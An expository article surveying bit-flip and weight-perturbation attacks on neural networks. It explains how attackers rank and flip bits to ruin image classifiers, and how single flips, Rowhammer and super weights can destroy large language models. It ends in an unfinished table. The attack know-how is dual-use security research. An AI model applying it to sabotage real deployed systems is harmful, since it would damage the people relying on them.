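# Adversarial weight perturbations and bit-flip attacks on neural networks

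## What does it mean to attack a network through its weights?

An adversarial weight perturbation is a change to the stored numbers of a trained neural network, chosen to make the network fail or behave as the attacker wishes. A bit-flip attack does this by inverting single bits in memory. Research on the subject grew out of a contrast between chosen and random changes. In *Bit-Flip Attack*, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) reduced a standard image classifier to random guessing by flipping 13 of its 93 million bits, whereas 100 random flips lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Neural networks were thought to tolerate errors in their stored numbers, and this is mostly true of random errors in 8-bit storage.

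### Weights, loss and gradient

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each possible label, by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds constants called biases, and applies a non-linear function to the result. The weights determine what the network computes. A full set of weight values is a point in weight space, which has one dimension per weight. ResNet-18, the classifier in the experiment above, has 11.7 million weights, and a large language model has billions.

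Training begins from random weights and tries to lower a single number, the loss, which measures how wrong the outputs are on given data. For a classifier the usual loss on one example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The gradient is the list of slopes that describes how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, and an algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list by working backwards through the layers. Gradient descent then moves every weight a little way downhill:

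new weight = old weight − step size × slope

If the slope at a weight of 0.05 is +2 and the step size is 0.001, the weight becomes 0.048. Training repeats this update many thousands of times on different batches of data.

Anyone who has the weights and a few examples can compute the gradient used in training and change the weights to increase the loss instead. For a small perturbation, the loss rises by roughly the sum, over all weights, of slope times change, so the gradient also identifies the weights where a given change does the most harm. A bit flip is often too large for that estimate to be reliable, so attackers tend to use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then measure the actual loss for each one.

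### Changing an input and changing a weight

The better-known way to attack a network is to alter its input and leave its weights unchanged. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) computed the gradient of the loss with respect to an image's pixels, then shifted every pixel by the same tiny amount, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. The altered image can look unchanged to a person while the network mislabels it with high confidence. But this affects only that image, so the attacker has to repeat the process for the next one.

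A changed weight is used for every input until somebody reloads or retrains the model. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Fault Sneaking Attack*, call this the global effect of perturbing parameters. Because the same altered network processes every image, an attacker can realistically aim only to reduce accuracy to the level of random guessing, whereas tailoring a perturbation to each image can push accuracy to 0%. Rakin and colleagues therefore count an attack on the weights as complete when accuracy falls to about 10% on a ten-class task or 0.1% on a thousand-class one.

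The global effect of changing weights is a problem for an attacker who wants only a few inputs to be misclassified. Zhao and colleagues therefore search for a perturbation that gives chosen images chosen wrong labels while leaving the labels of a set of other images unchanged. They also look for the smallest such perturbation, and how to measure its size depends partly on how the hardware stores a weight.

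### How a computer stores a weight

Many deployed networks use quantization, which stores each weight as a small integer times a scale. Rakin and colleagues give each layer one scale and choose it so that the layer's largest weight lands on 127, the largest signed 8-bit integer. If the largest weight is 1.27, the scale is 0.01, and a weight of 0.05 becomes the integer 5. The bits follow a convention called two's complement, in which the leftmost bit counts for −128 and the others for 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1:

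weight = scale × (−128·b₇ + 64·b₆ + 32·b₅ + … + 2·b₁ + b₀)

The integer 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping the leftmost bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123, so the weight goes from 0.05 to −1.23. Flipping the rightmost bit instead gives 4, so the weight becomes 0.04. Flipping the leftmost bit always moves a weight in this layer by 1.28, slightly more than the layer's largest weight. The change is large but bounded, because eight bits can only represent weights from −1.28 to 1.27 in this layer.

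Floating-point formats have no such tight limit. They represent a number as a sign, a fraction between 1 and 2 (the mantissa), and a power of two (the exponent). In the standard 16-bit format, five bits hold the exponent, with 15 added to it so that the stored value is never negative. The number 0.02 is about 1.28 × 2⁻⁶, so its stored exponent is 9, or 01001 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶ = 65,536 and turns 0.02 into about 1,311. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in large language models, the exponent has eight bits and the top one is worth 128. The same flip multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ and turns 0.02 into roughly 7 × 10³⁶.

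*RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) gives a general rule for how much a bit flip changes a weight. If exponent bits are numbered from zero, starting at the least significant, flipping bit *p* from 0 to 1 multiplies the value by 2 to the power 2ᵖ, and flipping it from 1 to 0 divides the value by the same factor. Flipping the sign bit changes the value by twice its size, and flipping one mantissa bit changes it by at most half its size. The direction of an exponent flip matters a great deal, since division can only move a weight towards zero. In experiments on small image classifiers, *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019) found that nearly all the serious damage came from exponent bits, and only from flips from 0 to 1. Most weights in a typical trained network are smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is 0 and an attacker can flip it to 1.

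For a weight between 1 and 2, flipping the top exponent bit sets all the exponent bits to 1, a pattern that the format reserves for infinity and "not a number". (*Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) gives the result for 1.5 in 32-bit format as 3.1 × 10³⁸, which appears to be a mistake, though it correctly says that flipping the lowest mantissa bit changes the weight by about 10⁻⁷.) Physical faults show the same difference between formats. *The Weight of a Bit* (2026), a study of electromagnetic pulses aimed at small embedded devices, found that one pulse turned about 1.3% of the 32-bit weights in an affected block into "not a number" and stretched the range of the rest by a factor of around 10³⁹. Weights stored as 8-bit or 4-bit integers can't grow this much because the scale limits their range.

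The opening contrast therefore holds for quantized weights but may not hold for others. Rakin and colleagues themselves found that flipping the top exponent bit of one randomly chosen weight was enough to wreck a floating-point ResNet-18. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and intermediate results of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-weight language model in bfloat16. Accuracy was already dropping at one error per 10 billion bits, and it fell to chance in every trial at one per billion. Those rates amount to about 13 and 130 flips in the weights alone.

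Networks with 8-bit weights usually keep biases and a few other small lists of numbers in 32-bit form, where a flip can do far more damage. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters*, Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues (2026) found that one random flip in these lists lowered a quantized ResNet-18's accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, against a median of zero for a flip in the 8-bit weights. The lists are so short that random flips seldom hit them, which partly explains why up to 64 flips spread over all the stored bits left median accuracy virtually unchanged on most of the ten models in the study.

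### Few large changes or many small ones

A bit-flip attack alters a handful of weights, often by a lot. A dense perturbation alters all or most of them by an amount too small to notice in any one. The literature calls both "small", and three measures keep them apart:

- the count of changed weights, written L0;
- the largest single change, written L∞;
- the Euclidean length, written L2, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

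Take a network of 11.7 million weights and compare 13 top-bit flips at the scale of 0.01 used above with a shift of 0.001 in every weight. (The shift needs floating-point storage, because it is finer than the 8-bit steps.)

| Perturbation | Weights changed (L0) | Largest change (L∞) | Euclidean length (L2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 top-bit flips | 13 | 1.28 | 4.6 |
| Every weight shifted by 0.001 | 11.7 million | 0.001 | 3.4 |

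The two perturbations have about the same Euclidean length. By the other two measures, they differ by factors of roughly a million and a thousand, in opposite directions. The appropriate measure depends on what the attacker can do. Inducing faults in memory takes more work for each additional weight altered, which is why Zhao and colleagues minimize the number of altered weights. An attacker who can replace the whole model file can change every weight with no extra effort, and may care more that no single weight looks odd.

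Yu, Wang and Gao (2022), in *Adversarial Parameter Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, studied dense perturbations with a limit on the largest change. They looked for nearby weights that leave accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged but make the network much easier to fool with slightly altered images. An ordinary accuracy test would not reveal the change. They proved that such weights exist if the network is deep enough and meets certain other conditions. Evidence about one kind of perturbation doesn't automatically carry over to the other. A network might withstand any dense shift of 0.001 and still fail after a dozen bit flips, or the reverse.

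### What the attacker knows and controls

Most published attacks assume a "white-box" attacker, who knows the network's structure and the value of every weight. The attacker usually also has a little data, though not the training set. Rakin and colleagues used 128 or 256 images per search, with the undamaged network's outputs as the labels. Zhao and colleagues also assume that the attacker knows where each weight sits in memory and can set any weight to any value its format allows, which they present as a deliberately severe test.

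Attacks on language models still rest on similar assumptions. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026), in *TFL*, assume the attacker has the weights, gradients from a small set of prompts, a program running on the same machine as the victim, and up to 50 bit flips. The flips come from Rowhammer, a hardware fault in which repeated access to one row of memory disturbs neighbouring rows. White-box knowledge is a plausible assumption because many organizations run models whose weights anyone can download. In the attack that *Flipping Minds by Flipping Bits* (2026) describes, the attacker identifies the model from a few exchanges with it, downloads the public copy, searches that copy offline for the critical bits, and accesses the victim's machine only to flip them. This approach does not work against a model whose weights are secret.

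Abumandour and colleagues argue that the usual attack relies on three unstated assumptions: the attacker has the exact weights and some test data, every chosen bit flips, and the weights do not change between the search and the attack. Their attack avoids all three by targeting the short high-precision lists and accepting a flip anywhere in them. The attacker must still know the network's structure. These flips degrade the model without giving the attacker fine control over its output. Steering it towards a particular output, as Guo and colleagues do, requires a search over known weights.

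### Why training does not end up there

Changing a few bits can turn a working network's weights into ruinous ones. Training also moves through weight space, but it doesn't end at settings that destroy accuracy because their loss is high and gradient descent moves toward lower loss. It is harder to explain why training would avoid bad settings whose training loss is as low as that of good ones. Examples include a network that fits its training data perfectly but does poorly on new data, and one with the hidden fragility that Yu and colleagues constructed.

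One possible answer is that bad weight settings with low training loss exist but fill only a tiny share of the low-loss region, so a process that doesn't search for them will almost never reach one. For the settings that Yu and colleagues describe, the share can't be zero. They point out that each such setting sits inside a small ball of others like it, because a network's outputs vary continuously with its weights. Their argument doesn't establish how large the share is.

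The other possible answer is that training never optimizes for the harmful directions. Bad settings of the weights may be common, or at least close by and easy to reach, but ordinary training misses them because its loss doesn't reward moving towards them. Both answers can be partly true, and they predict the same outcome for ordinary training but different outcomes when the objective changes. An objective that mildly favors bad settings should usually fail to find any if harmless settings fill most of the weight space, but it could be enough if training misses the bad ones only because its loss doesn't favor them.

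## How can a handful of bit flips ruin an image classifier?

Both answers depend on how easily someone can find harmful weight changes by searching for them. Researchers first studied this in image classifiers. In *Fault Injection Attack on Deep Neural Network*, Liu, Wei and colleagues (2017) made a floating-point network misclassify an input by altering a single bias. Rakin and colleagues later set out to improve on this early attack. Two studies in 2019 aimed to destroy a classifier's overall accuracy.

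### One flip in a floating-point network

In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues measured how common harmful bits are. They flipped every bit of every weight, one at a time, in eight small classifiers of handwritten digits and measured accuracy after each flip. The same test would have taken about 942 days on VGG16, a classifier with 138 million weights. For VGG16 and the study's four other networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, they flipped only the top exponent bit, in random samples of 20,000 weights.

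In a study of 19 networks, a weight counted as vulnerable if flipping one of its bits could remove more than a tenth of the network's accuracy. In 18 of the networks, between 41% and 51% of the weights were vulnerable. Every network had at least one weight where a single flip removed over 90% of the accuracy. Doubling the width of the layers barely changed the share of vulnerable weights.

The share of vulnerable weights is close to half because of ReLU, the function that most of these networks apply after each layer. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. If a flip makes a positive weight enormous, the layer's output also becomes enormous and overwhelms the other values. If the weight is negative, the output is usually hugely negative, and ReLU turns it into zero. Using other functions changed the share as expected. With PReLU, which lets negative values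 through, 99% of the weights were vulnerable. With ReLU6, which also cuts off outputs above 6, the share in a digit classifier fell from 50% to 1.4%.

These shares are also an attacker's odds of doing damage by flipping a bit in a random weight. An attacker who knows nothing about VGG16 but flips the top exponent bit of one random weight has about a 42% chance of reducing its accuracy by a tenth. So it was not unusual that a random flip ruined Rakin and colleagues' floating-point ResNet-18, though a different random flip might have had no effect.

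In a test of single bit flips, storing the weights of LeNet-5, a small digit classifier, as 8-bit integers cut the vulnerable share from 49% to zero. The test did not cover short sequences of flips, which Rakin and colleagues were looking for.

### Progressive bit search

Their method, progressive bit search, adds flips one by one. In each round, the attacker

1. runs a batch of images through the network and computes the slope of the loss for every stored bit;
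2. takes the bit with the steepest slope in each layer, flips it, measures the loss on the same images, and flips it back;
3. compares the measured losses and permanently flips the bit from the layer where the loss was highest;
4. starts again with the damaged network, until accuracy reaches chance level.

A slope for a bit may sound odd, since a bit can only be 0 or 1. But in two's complement a weight is a sum of its bits, each multiplied by a place value, so the chain rule of calculus gives

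slope for a bit = slope for its weight × scale × place value

The leftmost bit counts for the most (−128), so the steepest slope in a layer always belongs to the leftmost bit of some weight. The sign of the slope also matters, because a bit can only change in one direction. Flipping a 0 should raise the loss if the slope is positive, and flipping a 1 should raise it if the slope is negative. Otherwise, the attacker leaves the bit alone.

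As an example with invented numbers, suppose a three-layer network starts with a loss of 0.9 on the attacker's images. Layer 1 has a scale of 0.01 and contains a weight of 0.05, where the slope of the loss is −0.8. The leftmost bit of that weight is 0, and setting it to 1 would change the weight by −1.28. The slope for the bit is therefore −0.8 × −1.28, or about 1.0, which is positive, so the flip should raise the loss. Suppose no other bit in layer 1 has a steeper slope, and the attacker finds candidates in the other layers the same way.

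| Invented example | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1: steepest slope | 1.0 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| Round 1: loss after trial flip | **2.6** | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| Round 2: steepest slope | 1.3 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Round 2: loss after trial flip | 3.1 | **5.4** | 2.9 |

In round 1 the slopes point to layer 2, but a flip changes a weight too much for slopes to predict the damage reliably. The trial flip in layer 1 does more damage, so the attacker keeps that flip. Round 2 starts from a loss of 2.6. The attacker recalculates the slopes, and this time the flip in layer 2 does the most damage. It may be a different bit from the one tried in layer 2 in round 1.

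ResNet-18 has about twenty layers of weights, so a round takes one gradient calculation and about twenty trials. Trying every bit would take 93 million trials.

### The 2019 experiment

Rakin and colleagues ran the search on standard ImageNet classifiers, which they converted to 8-bit weights without retraining. ResNet-18 labelled 69.8% of the test images correctly in floating point and 69.5% after conversion. They attacked it five times, each time with a different random sample of images, and counted the flips it took to lower accuracy on the whole test set below 0.2%. The median was 13 flips out of 93.5 million bits, with accuracy ending at about 0.1%. As a control, they flipped 100 random bits, which lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points. The larger ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 took 11 flips each, and AlexNet, an older design with far more weights, took 17. Sample size made little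 difference, although 16 images worked slightly less well than larger samples.

An accuracy of 0.1% is chance level because the test images are spread evenly over 1,000 classes. To score lower, a network would have to retain some ability to recognize images but answer wrongly. This can happen in small networks. In *Impactful Bit-Flip Search on Full-precision Models*, Levy, Benedek and Sharif (2024) removed 97% of the accuracy of a digit classifier with 50,000 weights, leaving it at 3% or less, compared with 10% for guessing. They had to test every weight.

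There are about 10⁹⁴ ways to choose 13 bits out of 93.5 million. Progressive bit search tries a few hundred single flips, with no guarantee of finding the best set. It seems to work because many different sets will ruin the classifier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, five attacks on an 8-bit ResNet-32 with different samples of images all succeeded, taking 8, 9, 12, 13 and 31 flips. Occasionally an attack needs many more flips than usual. One attack on a 4-bit ResNet-44 took 50, while the other four took 14 to 16.

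Recomputing the gradients after each flip also matters. Levy and colleagues measured the harm from flipping each weight's top exponent bit separately in the digit classifier, then made the worst flips all at once. The worst 35 removed 97% of the accuracy, but the worst 140 removed only 89%, because flips that do harm alone can partly cancel each other. In another attack, they kept every altered weight within the range of values already in the network, which limited the harm from any single flip. Choosing 70 such flips at once removed 8% of a VGG classifier's accuracy, while choosing them in ten rounds of seven, with new gradients each round, removed 84%.

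Other details of the search appear to matter less. In *NeuroAttack*, Venceslai, Marchisio and colleagues (2020) skipped the comparison between layers and chose the weight with the steepest slope in the whole network. They flipped its most harmful bit, then repeated the search without that weight. Four flips cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 79% to about 10%, though two classifiers for digits needed about 30 flips.

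### Attacking without real images

Progressive bit search uses the gradient of the loss on some data, so it needs images. An attacker may not have any if, for example, the network works on medical records. *BDFA* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) makes substitute images from the network itself. Many classifiers contain batch-normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them and store their average and spread from training. These stored statistics contain a little information about what the training images looked like.

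The attacker starts with images of random noise and gives each one an arbitrary label. Gradient descent then adjusts the pixels, while the weights stay fixed, to minimize

α × (mismatch with the stored statistics) + β × (loss on the arbitrary labels)

where α and β set the balance between the two. After 500 steps or so, the images produce internal statistics close to those of real photographs, and the network tends to give them their assigned labels. The attacker then uses them in the ordinary search.

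Ghavami and colleagues tested the attack with synthetic images on 8-bit networks. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, four flips cut a ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.96% to 13.94%. The 13.94% appears to be an average, since four of the five runs ended below 9%. Real images still made the attack more effective in three of the four combinations of network and dataset. After 30 flips on CIFAR-10, for instance, VGG16 kept 24.3% accuracy with synthetic images and 11.5% with real ones. The attacker still needs the network's structure, all its weights and the ability to run it many times. This method of making images also depends on batch normalization, which not every network has.

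### Attacking without running the network

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, found that an attacker often doesn't need gradients either. Their attack, Deep Neural Lesion, picks the weights with the largest absolute values in the first ten layers and flips their sign bits. In floating point, this turns a weight *w* into −*w*.

Convolutional networks slide small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, and many kernels in the early layers detect edges. Flipping the sign of one weight can ruin an edge detector, but a second flip in the same kernel may partly undo the damage, so the attacker flips at most one weight per kernel. In MobileNetV3-Large, two flips removed 81% of the accuracy. A third flip in an already damaged kernel reduced the loss to 47%, while a third flip in a different kernel increased it to 94%.

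Galil and colleagues give a rough calculation to explain why large weights make good targets. At the end of training the slopes are close to zero, so the rise in the loss depends mostly on curvature, which is how fast the slope itself changes. If the curvature at a weight is *h*, changing that weight by *d* raises the loss by about ½*hd*². A sign flip changes the weight by 2*w*, so

rise in loss ≈ ½*h*(2*w*)² = 2*hw*²

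If the curvature is about the same throughout a layer, flipping a weight of 0.9 does nine times as much harm as flipping one of 0.3. But equal curvature is a strong assumption, and the formula is reliable only for small changes, while these flips are large. The case for the method therefore depends on its results.

Those results vary widely across the 48 ImageNet classifiers in the study. One flip removed 97% of MnasNet-0.5's accuracy and 87% of GoogLeNet's. A sign flip can evidently do severe harm, although *Terminal Brain Damage* had argued that it can't because it changes a typical weight by at most two. Other networks lost much less accuracy, even after ten flips. ConvNeXt-Base lost 28% and ResNet-152 lost 32%.

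A variant of the attack runs the network once on random noise, forwards and backwards, and uses the gradient to refine the ranking by size. Galil and colleagues report that 43 of the 48 classifiers lost more than 60% of their accuracy after ten flips. This count seems to be for the variant, because at least six classifiers lost less in their results for the version without any run. They also compared both versions with progressive bit search on 8-bit ImageNet classifiers. Each cell gives the number of flips and the share of the original accuracy that they removed.

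| Classifier | Progressive bit search | Deep Neural Lesion | Variant with one run on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 17 flips, 99.7% | 3 flips, 99.9% | 2 flips, 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5 flips, 99.7% | 8 flips, 99.7% | 1 flip, 99.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 10 flips, 90.9% | 5 flips, 99.3% | 4 flips, 99.1% |

An attacker with less information often needs fewer flips, so progressive bit search can fall well short of the best possible attack. The exact counts are somewhat uncertain. For ResNet-50, the paper's abstract reports a 99.8% drop in accuracy after two flips, the comparison lists eight flips or one, and the model-by-model results show a drop of only 52% after ten. These figures may come from different trained copies of the network. The number format also complicates the counts, because two's complement has no separate sign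 bit. Flipping the leftmost bit of 127 gives −1, and turning it into −127 takes several flips. Galil and colleagues list almost the same counts for full-precision networks, where flipping the sign bit does negate the weight, as they describe.

Deep Neural Lesion requires no images and almost no computing power. The attacker still has to read the weights to find the large ones, and be able to change them.

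### Attacking without knowing the weights

Abumandour and colleagues removed the need to read the weights as well. Their attack, CoarseHammer, exploits the high-precision biases in 8-bit classifiers. A layer adds up the products of its 8-bit numbers in a 32-bit total and stores its biases as 32-bit integers so that it can add them to that total directly. Flipping bit *k* of a bias changes its value by the scale times 2ᵏ, whatever the value was, so flipping a high bit causes an enormous change.

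A flip can't produce the huge values it can in floating point, because the network clips each layer's output to the 8-bit range. But if a flip pushes one channel of the output to the end of that range, the channel has the same value for every image and no longer carries any information. The damage then spreads through the network. In ResNet-18, the median flip in a high-precision list altered 54% of intermediate values by more than 10%, compared with 1% for a flip in the 8-bit weights.

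The attacker chooses targets by ranking the lists, with short lists and those that several operations read at the top. Abumandour and colleagues first assumed that every attempted flip succeeds, and drew the bits at random from the high-precision lists of six image and audio classifiers. Each classifier fell to chance level within 32 flips in about 90% of runs or more. ResNet-50 was the hardest, with a median of 14 flips in the successful runs, compared with 4 for ResNet-18. On four of the classifiers the median was between 2 and 4 flips, whereas progressive bit search, with full knowledge of the weights, needed between 6 and 19.

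The attack doesn't depend on the values of the weights, so it also works on a network whose owner keeps training it. Abumandour and colleagues trained each classifier for another 50 passes through its data and flipped up to four bits before each pass. Four of the six classifiers fell to chance level in every run. Further training repaired some of the damage in the other two, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which fell to chance in 92% and 44% of runs, respectively.

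The attacker still needs to know the network's structure, including the sizes of its lists, and needs a way to flip bits in the right ones. The flips are random within those lists, so the attack needs much less exact targeting than the 2019 experiment suggested, at least on networks that store a few of their numbers at high precision.

### Number formats and architectures

Using fewer bits per weight gives little protection. Rakin and colleagues attacked four sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit weights. They usually needed about 20 flips or fewer and saw no clear trend with the number of bits. CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to chance level in 95% to 99% of runs against ResNets with 6-bit and 4-bit weights, because their biases stay at 32 bits.

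The evidence on one-bit weights conflicts. Abumandour and colleagues cite earlier work in which converting ResNet-20 to one-bit weights raised the average number of flips that progressive bit search needs from 28 to 541. But Galil and colleagues removed 96.5% of the accuracy of a one-bit ResNet-18 by flipping ten signs. The networks and attacks differ, so one-bit weights might resist one kind of attack but not another.

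When weights are stored in floating point, the most harmful kind of bit to flip depends on the network. Galil and colleagues compared ten sign flips with ten flips of the top exponent bit on 11 classifiers. Sign flips did more damage on six and exponent flips on five. ViT-B/16, which uses the same kind of layers as language models, lost 99.8% of its accuracy to sign flips and 82% to exponent flips. ResNet-18 lost 71% to sign flips and 99.9% to exponent flips. Galil and colleagues conclude that sign flips are usually the stronger attack on image models, but a six-to-five split is weak evidence for that.

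Galil and colleagues found no clear relation between size and vulnerability across five families of classifiers. The position of a flip often matters more than the network's size. When Rakin and colleagues flipped 20 bits in the first layer of a VGG16 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy fell to 10%, but 20 flips in the last layer left it at 85%. They suggest that an early error grows as it passes through the later layers, though they add that this may be too simple for ResNets, which have connections that skip layers and where the attack's search spreads its flips more evenly.

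The effect of position is clearest in ShuffleNetV2, because its largest weights are in its later layers. Flipping the sign of the largest weight in the whole network reduced its accuracy by about 0.1%, while flipping the sign of the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 94%.

Networks also differ in how much random damage they can tolerate. Many of the 48 ImageNet classifiers lost little accuracy even after 100,000 random sign flips, but 16 lost at least half their accuracy.

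## How can one flipped bit break a large language model?

Large language models have hundreds of times as many weights as ResNet-18, and routine changes to those weights do little harm. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024; not the Yu, Wang and Gao of the dense attack described earlier) rounded both the weights and the intermediate results of Llama-7B to 8 bits, which raised its perplexity only from 5.68 to 5.83. Perplexity measures the uncertainty in a model's prediction of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. A perplexity of 5.7 is about as much uncertainty as a choice between 5.7 equally likely tokens. Pruning, which sets weights to zero, also does surprisingly little harm. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, 2026) cites earlier work that removed 30% to 50% of the weights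 of pretrained models, smallest first, without retraining.

These tests are weak evidence of how a model handles bit flips, though. Rounding moves each weight by at most half a step, and pruning the smallest weights removes numbers that were already close to zero. An attacker can instead make a large change to a weight that much of the model depends on.

### How one bad value spreads

Language models are transformers, which keep a long list of numbers, called a vector, for each token of the text. The vectors pass through a stack of blocks. Karamat, Saif and Chamon (2025), in *BitFlipScope*, a study of how to locate and repair corrupted weights, write the effect of one block as

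new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

This running sum is called the residual stream. Each block adds to the sum without overwriting it, so if one block adds an enormous number, that number stays unless a later block happens to cancel it.

Normalization layers then shrink the rest of the vector. Before each attention or feed-forward step, most current models divide the vector by its root mean square, which keeps its overall size constant. Suppose a vector has 4,096 entries of size 1, and a flipped bit raises one of them to 10,000. The root mean square goes from 1 to about 156, so the next step receives 64 for the corrupted entry and about 0.006 for every other entry. (This example ignores the learned factor that also multiplies each entry.) The other entries still carry information about the text, but at less than a hundredth of their usual size.

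Attention spreads the damage from one token to another. For each token, it mixes in information from earlier tokens, in proportions that depend on how well their vectors match, so a corrupted vector can change both the proportions and the information. The model also applies the same altered weight to every token, so the fault can spread even without attention. Errors can also spread during generation, because the model produces one token at a time and uses its earlier output as input. *SilentStriker* (2025), a paper on stealthier attacks, gives this feedback as a reason why one corrupted weight is a particular risk in language models.

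### Super weights

Language models depend on a few extreme values even when nobody has tampered with them. Yu and colleagues identified one weight in Llama-7B that they call a super weight. Setting it to zero reduced the model's average accuracy on seven tests from 70.1% to 35.1% and raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 5.67 to 1,211. When they kept the super weight and zeroed 7,000 other very large weights, some of them larger than the super weight, average accuracy fell only to 69.2%.

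Super weights sit in the down-projection, the last matrix of a block's feed-forward step. Each output of this matrix is a sum of inputs times weights:

output *j* = Σₖ (weight *jk* × input *k*)

Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights, and usually many terms contribute to it. At a super weight, a very large input is multiplied by a large weight, and their product dominates the sum. Yu and colleagues call the resulting huge output a super activation. The residual stream carries it through the remaining blocks, at the same position and the same size whatever the prompt. Setting the super weight to zero reduced the super activation by 75%.

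Super weights can therefore be found by running the model once on any prompt, without computing gradients. A spike among the inputs of a down-projection gives the weight's column, and a spike among the outputs gives its row. Most of the models that Yu and colleagues examined have three or fewer super weights, and Phi-3-mini has the most, with six. Their list includes one in block 24 of OLMo-7B, which has 32 blocks, although they write that super weights always lie in early blocks.

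Without its super weight, a model gives too much probability to words and punctuation that carry little meaning. In Llama-7B, the probability of "the" doubled and that of a comma rose tenfold. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability, while the damaged model's top prediction was "the", at 9.0%. When Yu and colleagues zeroed the super weight but restored the super activation, average accuracy rose to about 50%. The super activation therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the lost accuracy.

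A single bit flip can have the same effect as zeroing a weight. In bfloat16, the exponent bit worth 64 is 1 in practically every weight, and flipping it to 0 divides the weight by 2⁶⁴, so a weight of 0.5 becomes about 3 × 10⁻²⁰. *Terminal Brain Damage* had found serious harm in small image classifiers only from exponent flips from 0 to 1, which enlarge a weight, but for a super weight the danger is in shrinking it. Yu and colleagues multiplied super weights by factors of up to 3, and some of the larger factors slightly improved accuracy.

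Subramanian and colleagues confirmed the effect in five models, using super weight positions from the earlier work. In OLMo-1B, zeroing the super weights multiplied perplexity by 3,663. In five other models, they zeroed weights chosen only for their size and found no measurable effect. They conclude that the phenomenon isn't universal, but they didn't look for activation spikes in those five models, so their test may have missed the super weights. One of the five was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of Llama-3-8B, where they had confirmed the effect.

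In one experiment, training only the 100 largest weights of OLMo-1B while freezing the rest reduced accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of four-choice science questions, from 61% to 25%, which is chance level. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the down-projections instead raised accuracy to 64%. When only the largest weights were trained, the training loss fell but perplexity on new text rose sharply. Evidently, gradient descent can reach a bad setting with a low training loss if it can change only these weights, whereas ordinary training changes all the weights together.

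### Searching billions of weights

Zeroing a super weight requires no search over bits, but it is only one way of doing harm. Das, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *AttentionBreaker*, looked for the smallest set of flips that would ruin a model. Progressive bit search recalculates the slopes after each flip, and Das and colleagues argue that this takes too much time and memory for current language models. Their method narrows the search in stages. It

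1. ranks the layers by how sensitive the model is to changes in each one;
2. selects a subset of weights in a critical layer;
3. runs an evolutionary algorithm, GenBFA, which combines and randomly alters candidate sets of weights, keeping those that do the damage with fewer flips.

In an 8-bit Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these stages narrowed the candidates from 8 billion weights to 5,872 and then to 3. Three flips cut the model's accuracy from 67.3% to 0% on MMLU, a set of four-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The attack took 28 flips with 4-bit weights and 45,811 flips on BitNet, a model designed for extremely low-precision weights.

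Each count is the number of flips one search needed, and a better search may need fewer. In *SBFA*, an earlier paper by the team behind *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) ran progressive bit search on an 8-bit Llama-3-8B-Instruct and also reached 0% with three flips, but their own method needed only one. They also ruined Qwen-1.8B with one flip. An earlier study had flipped 500 sign bits in that model with negligible loss of accuracy, but the model appeared robust because the bits were poorly chosen.

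Guo and colleagues consider only flips that keep a weight between the smallest and largest values already in its layer. They give each weight an impact score:

impact score = size of the slope × largest change that one permitted flip can make

For example, a layer's weights might range from −1 to 1, and one of its 16-bit weights might be 0.5. Flipping that weight's top exponent bit would give 32,768, which is outside the range and so not permitted. Flipping the last mantissa bit would give 0.500488. Flipping the sign bit would give −0.5, a change of 1, which is the largest change a permitted flip can make. If the slope is 0.3, the impact score is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.

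The attacker needs only the 100 highest scores, so the search can skip most weights. No permitted flip can change a weight by more than the width of its layer's range, which is 2 in this example. Suppose the 100th-best score so far is 0.5. A weight with a slope of 0.2 can score at most 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so neither it nor any weight in that layer with a smaller slope can be in the top 100. The search therefore checks each layer's weights in order, largest slope first, and moves to the next layer once no remaining weight can reach the top 100. For Qwen3-14B, this cut the number of scores to compute from 14.8 billion to 15,569.

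The attacker then tries each of the 100 candidates on 100 test questions and keeps the most harmful one. The whole attack on Qwen3-14B took about 18 minutes on one data-centre GPU, most of it spent on these trials.

One bit flip reduced MMLU accuracy to 0% in all seven models that Guo and colleagues tested in bfloat16. The table shows how many candidate flips could each push accuracy below the 25% expected from guessing.

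| Model | MMLU accuracy before, bfloat16 | Ruinous single bits, bfloat16 | Ruinous single bits, 8-bit weights only |
|---|---|---|---|
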